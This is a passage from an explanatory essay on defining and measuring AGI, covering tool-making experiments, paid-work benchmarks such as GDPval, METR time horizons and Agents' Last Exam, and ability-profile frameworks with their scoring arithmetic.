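10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3.

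The model needs another ten actions to use the keys, bringing the total to 39.3. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues add 20% and round down, so the budget is 47 actions.

A model that never builds the machine can spend 37 of these actions examining doors, which gives it an 81% chance of finding every key. Building the machine is safer. Four types of shard make six possible pairs. Even if the model has to try all six, and then spends two actions on each door to make a key and use it, it has 47 − 6 − 20 = 21 actions left to find the shards, which gives it about a 99% chance of finding all four types.

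#### Larger models built less often

Each model played 180 games, with nine to eleven doors and two to four types of shard. Larger models generally won more often, but they didn't always build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (27B) built it less often than the one with 4 billion. The larger models were generally at least as good at finding the shards and at winning once they had the machine, so the difference was in recognizing that the shards could be used to build it.

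A second experiment tested recognition separately. Models had to do long division and could call between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool gave the answer, and the others returned "no result". Here, recognition is the probability that the model tries the right tool before it answers. In a second version, the models were also told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one.

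| Qwen3.5 model | Recognition without the hint | Recognition with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Without the hint, recognition fell from 0.29 for the smallest model to 0.02 for the largest, while the share of problems they got right rose from 0.46 to 0.88. The smallest model solved only 35 of 180 problems by hand, so trying the tools made sense. The largest solved 157 by hand and rarely tried any tools, but the hint raised its average from 0.2 to 5.6 tool calls per problem.

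The largest model was therefore able to search for a tool but usually didn't. That seems sensible, since a person who is good at long division would also ignore unlabelled buttons that might do nothing. But some models didn't use the tools even when they needed them. The 32B model in the older Qwen3 family solved none of its problems by hand, yet its recognition was only 0.06 without the hint, compared with 0.85 with it.

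An important limitation of the second experiment as a test of tool making is that the tools already exist. It measures whether a model will try an unfamiliar tool, not whether it can think of one and build it. All of its models are fairly small, and Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues turned off written reasoning in the two newer families. Both experiments also have few repetitions at each setting. The meaningless names make it hard to know how models would behave in a real office or workshop, where names usually offer clues. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suspect that medium-sized models ignore the tools because they are overconfident, but they haven't tested this directly.

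#### When a tool is worth making

Making a tool is sometimes the wrong choice. If a script takes 30 minutes to write and saves two minutes on each invoice, it saves time overall only after 15 invoices. Someone with only five invoices should process them by hand. A good test would include some jobs where a tool is clearly worthwhile and others where it isn't, to identify systems that build tools regardless.

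Testers could also run each job twice, once with no mention of tools and once with a request to make one. A system that succeeds only when asked has the skill but doesn't recognise when to use it, while one that fails both times may lack the skill.

### How good a criterion is tool making?

A system can make tools without having general intelligence. A short program with fixed rules could win Lomekwi almost every time by collecting every type of shard, trying every pair and using the machine on every door. It would get near-perfect scores for curiosity, recognition and efficiency but couldn't do anything else. As with animals, making a wide variety of tools would be stronger evidence of general intelligence, but Tool-Genesis and the self-improving agents cover only software.

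Someone with general intelligence can also fail a test of tool making. Most people work with tools that others made, and very few could write a server for Tool-Genesis. Drexler imagines an expert who can't form new long-term memories because of a drug. This person might still solve difficult problems brilliantly, but would do badly on any test that required building up a collection of tools and remembering what each one was for.

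A judge can test a tool made on request by running it. Testing whether a system recognises the need for a tool is much harder, because the judge has to create a situation where a tool would help without giving this away. Small details of that situation can greatly affect the result. Opus, for example, went from 26 wins to none because its objects had different names.

Developers can also train for these tests. Xia and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on Tool-Genesis, and its scores improved at all four levels. Developers may be able to improve recognition without training the model. One sentence in the instructions raised the 27B model's recognition from 0.02 to 0.60, and a company could put a similar sentence in its harness. A judge should therefore read all of a system's instructions before giving it credit for thinking of a tool.

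## Judging by paid work

Some definitions of AGI are based only on whether a system can perform the jobs people do for a living, not on how it works or whether it makes its own tools.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, who had predicted in 1995 that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably is a measure of progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

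Nilsson gave a sample of 22 occupations from an American job-listing service, including receptionist, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. People do all of these jobs, but he expected some colleagues to complain that machines never would. His reply was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

No single person can do every paid job well. A good geographer may be a poor marriage counsellor, so the full list of jobs describes the abilities of a whole workforce. Measuring the share of jobs a system can do makes the test less demanding, but someone still has to decide what share is enough.

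According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson later amended his criterion. Machines only have to be able to automate the jobs, even if employers haven't replaced anyone, partly because many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip manufacturing did.

Foresight Institute points out that the law of comparative advantage implies people could still have useful work even if machines were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because an hour of her legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. The number of people with jobs therefore can't settle whether machines pass Nilsson's test.

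### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but people still use the charter's definition. Each part of it can be read loosely or strictly.

| Phrase | Loose reading | Strict reading |
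|---|---|---|
| "highly autonomous" | Finishes a task that a person has chosen and explained | Runs a job for months and decides what needs doing |
| "outperform humans" | Produces work at least as good as a typical employee's | Beats the best specialists on quality, speed and cost |
| "most" | Just over half of the tasks on some list | Nearly every occupation |
| "economically valuable work" | Desk work that somebody pays for today | All work of value, including building, nursing and unpaid care |

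Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. That leaves open how much guidance is too much, since human employees get instructions too. A system might work alone for an hour after an accountant picks a client, gathers the papers and tells it which tax form to fill in. A more autonomous system would notice that the client's return is due in three weeks and start asking for the missing receipts.

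Whether a model "outperforms humans" depends on which humans it is compared with and whether a draw counts. Suppose graders prefer a model's work to an expert's in 30% of comparisons, call it a draw in 25% and prefer the expert's in 45%. The model does at least as well as the expert 55% of the time, but outperforms the expert only 30% of the time. Human performance can also improve if people such as accountants start using the model, and a strict judge might then require the model alone to outperform an accountant who uses it.

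Whether a system can do "most" paid work depends on whether the judge counts workers or wages. An economy might have 100 workers, of whom 60 clean or care for people and earn $30,000 a year each, while 40 work in offices and earn $90,000 each. A system that could do all the office work and nothing else could do the jobs of 40% of the workers. Those jobs account for $3.6 million of the $5.4 million in wages, or 67%, so the system would meet the standard only if the judge counted wages.

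Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it. They find the $100 billion profit figure in OpenAI's leaked agreement with Microsoft much better defined than the definition in its charter. Their criticism is fair in at least one respect, because OpenAI could use the same definition to announce AGI under the loose readings or deny it under the strict ones.

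### Four ways to measure it

#### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the *GDPval* benchmark around OpenAI's interest in valuable work. They selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its work as digital. The resulting 44 occupations range from compliance officers to film editors, and their members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

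Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. To score a model, another expert from the same occupation compares the model's product with a human's, without being told which is which, and says which is better.

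In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% wins or draws. OpenAI's updated results put the top model at roughly 74%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard lists both wins alone and wins plus draws, so readers have to check which figure a headline uses.

The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a machine, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Two experts judging the same work gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

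Artificial Analysis has adapted the public tasks into a ranking in which models compete against each other. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with human work anchoring the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 sixth with 1830. On the usual Elo scale, a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, and the gap here is within the margins of error.

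#### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of about 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and small video games. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's.

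The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates GPT-6 Astra by almost a year, so it is better evidence of how demanding the projects are than of what current systems can do.

#### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of tasks instead. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI agents on the same ones. They then fit a curve that relates how long a task takes a person to how often the agent succeeds. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Task length refers to human time, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may work for much less than ten hours.

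When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. The uncertainty had also grown, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours, because the set had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the probability of success is

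P = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h))),

where *s* sets how steeply success falls. As an illustration, take *s* = 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.82. At the horizon, the odds are even. At twice the horizon, they are 1.82 to 1 against, so the agent succeeds about 35% of the time. At four times the horizon, they are 1.82², or 3.32, to 1 against, and it succeeds 1/4.32, or about 23%, of the time.

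The same arithmetic works for shorter tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Reaching those odds takes ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.31, halvings of the task length. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the curve gives these results.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
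| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A company that can accept one failure in five could give this agent two-hour tasks, but not ten-hour ones. If the company needs 99% reliability, the limit is about three minutes. The three-minute figure is the least trustworthy, because failures on very short tasks may have causes unrelated to length, such as a badly worded instruction.

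For the agent to do a task that takes a person a full working week with 80% reliability, its 50% horizon would have to grow from 10 hours to about 200. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at one doubling every seven months. METR has more recently estimated a faster pace.

#### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam from projects that more than 250 professionals had completed in their own jobs, often over days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including law, medicine and manufacturing, and leaves out sectors whose main work isn't digital. The agent works on a computer with the software that professionals in each field use. One example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah into a video of a race. The agent has to track the animal, cut it out of its background, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

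Programs check most of the results against a reference that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score anything. For example, if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, the agent scores zero, however well they shape the rest of the part.

AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported result for GPT-6 Astra on *Agents' Last Exam* as 59.3%, which includes partial credit. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, reports on its leaderboard that Astra fully completed only 34.2% of the tasks in the same run. The results also vary greatly with task difficulty.

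| Set of tasks | Fully completed | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 easier tasks) | 52.2% | 82.3% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks, covering every field) | 30.9% | 51.8% |
| Last-Exam (38 hardest tasks) | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| All public tasks | 34.2% | 59.3% |

Astra therefore completed four of the 38 hardest tasks. In June, when Sun and colleagues published the benchmark, most agents had completed none.

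The benchmark has since moved to a new set of 122 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives GPT-6 Astra 42.6% for fully completed tasks and 73.1% with partial credit. The model and harness have the same names as before, so the eight-point rise presumably comes from the new tasks. The later GPT-6.2 Astra leads Snorkel AI's newest list with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9%.

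### Why the measures give different impressions

Readers might conclude from GDPval that machines can already replace experts, and from the Remote Labor Index that they can hardly do anything. The models' ages explain only part of this contrast, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index and the 47.6% on GDPval both date from autumn 2025.

Much of the difference arises because one mistake can spoil the whole result, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each part of a 20-part project right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole project right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The 36% is what matters to a client who can't use an animation with a missing scene. The gap between Astra's two scores on Agents' Last Exam is of the same kind.

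Scores also depend on what the model's work is compared with. On GDPval, a model can win with a flawed report if the human's report has worse flaws. On Agents' Last Exam, it has to match a reference that experts have checked, so it could do a difficult task better than most professionals and still get zero.

GDPval tasks include all the context the model needs. In a real office, finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the tasks, the model did worse.

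The benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. Of the 55 fields in Sun and colleagues' classification, GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. About a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam call mainly for graphical software, such as a 3D modelling program, but agents often wrote scripts instead of using it. The researchers attributed about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. This suggests that the model lacked specialist knowledge more often than the ability to carry out its plan. Agents may make their own tools in these tasks because they don't know the trade, although toolmaking looked like a sign of intelligence in other settings.

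Time horizons give yet another impression because they are lengths of time, not percentages. On the illustrative curve, doubling an agent's horizon from five hours to ten raises its success rate on a 40-hour project only from 14% to 23%, so a client with such a project would still expect the agent to fail.

Even among tests of office work, a new model can score lower than its predecessor on one and higher on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its version of GDPval, but gained about 90 points on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks with thousands of source files. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, and its presentation on AA-Briefcase was worse than Sol's. Perhaps Astra analyses problems better but spends less effort on polishing the result, which graders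 would notice in slide decks.

### Does doing the jobs show general intelligence?

#### A job is more than its listed tasks

A receptionist at a doctor's surgery answers the phone, books appointments and greets visitors. She may also notice that a regular patient looks unusually pale, or know which doctor will agree to see one more person before lunch, though her job description mentions neither. A system might do every listed task well and still be a poor receptionist because it misses things like these.

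GDPval is a limited test of whether a machine can do a whole job, because Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge or on communication between people. In surveys, many AI researchers expect machines to take over whole occupations decades later than individual tasks, which suggests they think the difference is important.

A judge can add noticing a pale patient to the list of tasks, but only if someone thinks of it first. A better test is to give the system the job for three months, as an employer does with a new recruit. This is slow and expensive, and in a doctor's surgery it might be dangerous, but it would catch much of what a list leaves out.

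The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues in an essay for the OECD that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did. "Dishwasher" is one of the occupations on Nilsson's list, but the machine of that name sprays hot water inside a closed box instead of washing dishes by hand at a sink, and somebody has to load it. Automating a job in this way shows the intelligence of the engineers who redesigned the work. Anyone using paid work as evidence of a machine's intelligence has to check how much of the old job the machine does and how much people have rearranged the job to suit it.

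#### The set of paid jobs changes

In 1800, most people worked on the land. Tractors and combine harvesters now outperform people at most of that work, so someone who judged general intelligence by the jobs of 1800 might have to conclude that farm machinery has it, even though nobody thinks a tractor is generally intelligent.

Using today's jobs avoids this, but the list of jobs changes as machines improve. When a machine takes over part of a job, people usually move to the parts it can't do. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people are still paid for, machines will always seem bad at it. Weighting jobs by pay has a similar effect. If machines make translation almost free, translators earn less, so translation counts for less.

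The usual reply is to fix the list of occupations at one date and ask what machines could do, as Nilsson's amendment allows. A list from 2018 would keep the test from changing, and it is much more varied than one from 1800. But it wouldn't test whether a system can cope with an occupation that didn't exist when the judge wrote the list, which matters for general intelligence. To test that, a judge could keep the old list and add a few new occupations each year.

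#### Physical work may or may not count

Of Nilsson's 22 occupations, eight are plainly manual, including roofer's helper, farm worker and hand packer. A system without a body that could do all the others would cover 14 of the 22, or 64%. But security guards, tour guides, shop assistants and library assistants usually have to work in person. If these four jobs also require a body, the system would cover only ten, or 45%. Whether it can do "most" of the sample therefore depends on how the judge classifies these four jobs.

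There are good reasons to leave out manual work. A person with paralysed hands can't repair a roof, but that doesn't show a lack of intelligence, and METR restricts its definition to non-physical work. The argument for including manual work is that much of it also requires intelligence. A plumber has to work out where a leak inside a wall is coming from, and a home health aide has to tell when a patient is in pain. A judge could test this intelligence separately from physical ability by letting the system direct a person who supplies only the hands. If the system can find the leak by telling the person where to look and what to tap, it has the plumber's understanding.

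#### A collection of narrow systems might pass

The charter refers to "systems" in the plural. A company could therefore try to meet the definition by bundling a thousand separate programs, much as one might bundle a calculator with a spelling checker. One program might do tax returns and another contracts, but none could do any other program's job.

Defenders of the definition can reply that it makes no difference to a worker whether one program or a thousand took over her occupation. That is right for forecasting wages, but it doesn't help determine whether any of the programs is generally intelligent.

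Another objection, also made to Drexler's specialised services, is that something with a broad understanding would have to combine the programs for each new job. This is plausible for jobs such as lodging manager, but less so for proofreading.

The objection is mostly hypothetical for current AI systems. One model, GPT-6 Astra, used a single harness to attempt tasks in all 55 fields of Agents' Last Exam. It failed many of the tasks, but it did not need a different program for each.

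### Paid work and the four questions

A system without general intelligence could pass a test based on paid work, either because it is a collection of narrow programs or because engineers have reorganised the work around it. Passing in either way becomes less likely as the test covers a wider range of jobs and more work with unexpected problems.

OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a much higher bar than the intelligence of an individual human. Almost everyone with general intelligence would fail it, since a ten-year-old has no occupation and no adult outperforms other people at most of that work. A system could fall well short of the definition and still be as generally intelligent as the person testing it.

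Measuring performance on paid work takes a lot of experts' time. On GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine for each of 220 tasks. That is 1,980 comparisons for one model, or about a year of full-time work, unless graders rank several models at once. They also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

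Agents' Last Exam is cheaper. Astra's run cost about $1,100, and programs did most of the grading. However, a program can only grade work that has a checkable result. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task, since nothing determines whether the design is correct, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Yet people pay designers for new games, and architects, teachers and managers also do work that has no reference answer.

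Developers can raise a model's scores without improving the model much. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work and look at its documents as images, its success rate rose by five percentage points. To stop developers from training on the answers, Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of their tasks and plan to replace them regularly.

Training a model for paid work is less of a problem than training it for a puzzle. If a company trains a model on thousands of insurance claims and it then handles new claims well, an insurer gets what it wanted. But the result shows only that the model has learned to handle insurance claims. A job that its developers had never thought of would be a better test of its general intelligence.

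## Judging by the range of mental abilities compared with people

A definition based on paid work requires more than any one person can do. Another approach is to list people's mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and sight, and compare a machine with people on each. A machine then qualifies if it has roughly the same range of abilities as a person, whether or not anyone would pay for its work.

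### Levels of AGI

The approach grew out of *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They proposed a grid with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. Most of the levels are percentiles of skilled adults, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of them.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
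|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

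"Skilled" means that a person has the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends this choice by arguing that employers don't hire people at random. The choice makes a large difference. If one adult in 50 can translate from Finnish, the median translator is better at it than 99% of all adults.

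A competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most mental tasks, though it may do much better on some. It would therefore be an average translator, programmer and tax adviser at the same time. Nobody is all three, so the level is much more demanding than the word "competent" suggests.

The grid also has only one cell for each system. Todd, writing in early 2026, thought that the best models were superhuman at recalling information but worse than almost everyone at learning from more than about a week of experience, or at dealing with someone trying to scam them. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but a single level can't describe a system with such uneven abilities, so a judge needs a separate result for each ability.

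### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology.

The theory comes from about a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and checked which scores were correlated. People who do well at one vocabulary test usually do well at another, for example, so both tests probably measure the same broader ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

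Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
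| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
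| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a row | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding a rule from examples), 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (the card-sorting task). GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

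Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of their list of abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. A person with paralysed hands therefore loses few points. The list also leaves out specialist skills that earn money, because a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

The method describes the tasks to test but doesn't set a fixed exam. Testers can use the best questions available at the time and grade the answers themselves. This should keep the method from going out of date, but two careful testers could give the same model different scores.

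#### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model more than a year old. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) made a forecast for later models in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, going through the points GPT-5 missed and considering what it would take to gain each one. Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

They expected ordinary engineering to supply most of the points. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people average 88.9%. Progress was slower on judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, where the best models did only slightly better than chance. They thought only one domain, long-term memory storage, needed a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one that led to the first reasoning models.

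Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

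Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but draw on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence testing. Eight are basic:

- **Perception** is taking in information, such as images, sound and text.
- **Generation** is producing output, such as speech, text and movement.
- **Attention** is focusing on what matters.
- **Learning** is gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching.
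- **Memory** is keeping information and finding it again.
- **Reasoning** is drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition** is monitoring one's own thinking, such as knowing how sure to be of an answer.
- **Executive functions** include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues included them because a system might have all the basic faculties and still combine them poorly.

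Their protocol has three stages.

1. **Test the system on many tasks for each faculty.** The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on the answers, and an outside party should check them. They should also vary in format, because a model may do well at multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer.
2. **Give the same tasks to people.** The sample should represent the adult population with at least a secondary education. Participants get the same instructions as the machine.
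3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, the judge works out what percentage of the people the system outperformed, and how uncertain that figure is. The same model can give very different answers to the same question, so one run isn't enough.

Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten results into a total, because a total could hide a serious weakness in one faculty. They expect that even one such weakness would stop a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do.

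They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. This understates the system's performance, because few people are above the median on everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be. Human abilities tend to go together, however. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, each of a person's scores can be modelled as its own random number minus one that all ten scores share, with all eleven numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve. All ten scores are above the median only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven. About 91% of people would therefore fall below the median on at least one faculty.

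The paper profiles imaginary systems because good tests don't yet exist for half of the abilities on its list. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### How the two lists differ

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A domain of its own | Part of memory |
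| Attention | No domain of its own | A faculty of its own |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own, but models lose points for inventing facts | A faculty of its own |
| Social skill | Spread over knowledge, reasoning and vision | A faculty of its own |
| Speed | A domain of its own | Left out, but worth measuring separately |
| Physical movement | Left out | Part of generation |
| Tool use | Not listed | Part of generation |

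The choice of abilities affects a model's score. GPT-5 lost 43 points, seven of them on speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave out because it also depends on hardware and networks. Without the speed domain, its score would rise from 57% to 60% (54 out of 90). On the other hand, a model that is often sure of wrong answers would do worse on a list that includes metacognition among its ten abilities.

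Burnell and colleagues group tool use with controlling a robot and operating a computer under generation, by which they mean carrying out an action well, as distinct from deciding which action to take. A system that picks the right program but fills in the wrong details has a problem with generation, while one that competently runs the wrong program has a problem with reasoning or planning. In people, a brain injury can impair one of two similar abilities and spare the other, such as knowing what a hammer is for and being able to use it.

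Neither list includes tool making among its ten entries. A system that invents a useful tool would get credit only for the reasoning or planning involved. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of tools because a tool can hide a missing ability.

### Adding up the scores

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57. Because the scores are added, a point in one domain makes up for a missing point in any other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have something like amnesia if all its missing points were in long-term memory storage. They compare a mind to an engine, whose performance is limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

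If the engine comparison is right, the ten scores shouldn't be added together. The strictest alternative is to take the lowest score, which is zero for GPT-5. A milder one is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root. Uneven scores lower this mean, and a single zero makes it zero, so GPT-5 scores zero by this method too.

Both of these rules discard a lot of information. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero under either rule, although GPT-5 is plainly much more capable. The rules can also exaggerate small changes. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, its total would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

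#### A compromise between the rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all these rules as cases of one formula. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

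Fourati calculates the result for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He uses an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which added up to 58%.

| p | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over the whole range** | **24%** | **7%** |

His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of zero because he replaces each zero with a tiny number to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends too much on which number he chooses. With the final scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and using a thousandth gives about 31%, although no memory test could measure the difference between those two scores.

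Fourati's measure also penalizes a single gap heavily. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score a little under 40%. Fourati supports the 24% by pointing out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

#### Which rule is right?

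| Rule | What it assumes | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | A strength makes up for an equal weakness anywhere else | 57% |
| Geometric mean | Strengths help less when another score is low, and not at all when it is zero | 0% |
| Lowest score | Only the weakest ability matters | 0% |
| Fourati's average | Strengths make up for weaknesses to an uncertain extent | 24% |
| Count the domains with at least 8 points | A score below 8 is worth nothing | 3 of 10 |

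Deafness is a useful test of these rules. Someone who can't hear loses all ten points for auditory processing, and so scores zero by the geometric mean or the lowest score, however strong their other abilities are. By addition they could still score almost 90%, which is much more sensible but is still below the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI.

Results under the strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned its 6 points for auditory processing by recognising speech and speaking fairly naturally. It scored nothing for telling similar speech sounds apart, for rhythm or for musical judgement. If the lowest score counted within each domain too, GPT-5's auditory score would fall from 6 to 0. A fine enough division would give almost everyone a zero somewhere, so people who can't follow a beat, for example, wouldn't count as generally intelligent.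 Adding the scores avoids this problem because dividing a domain further doesn't change its total.

But adding up the domain scores also requires an arbitrary choice of how much each domain counts. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 51%.

No single rule suits every purpose. An employer who wants an assistant to remember clients for months needs to know that it scored zero on long-term memory, while one who wants help with calculus doesn't. A profile that shows a separate score for each ability is useful to both. A judge who must give a single verdict can set a minimum score for each ability that matters and explain why it matters.

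### What "human level" refers to

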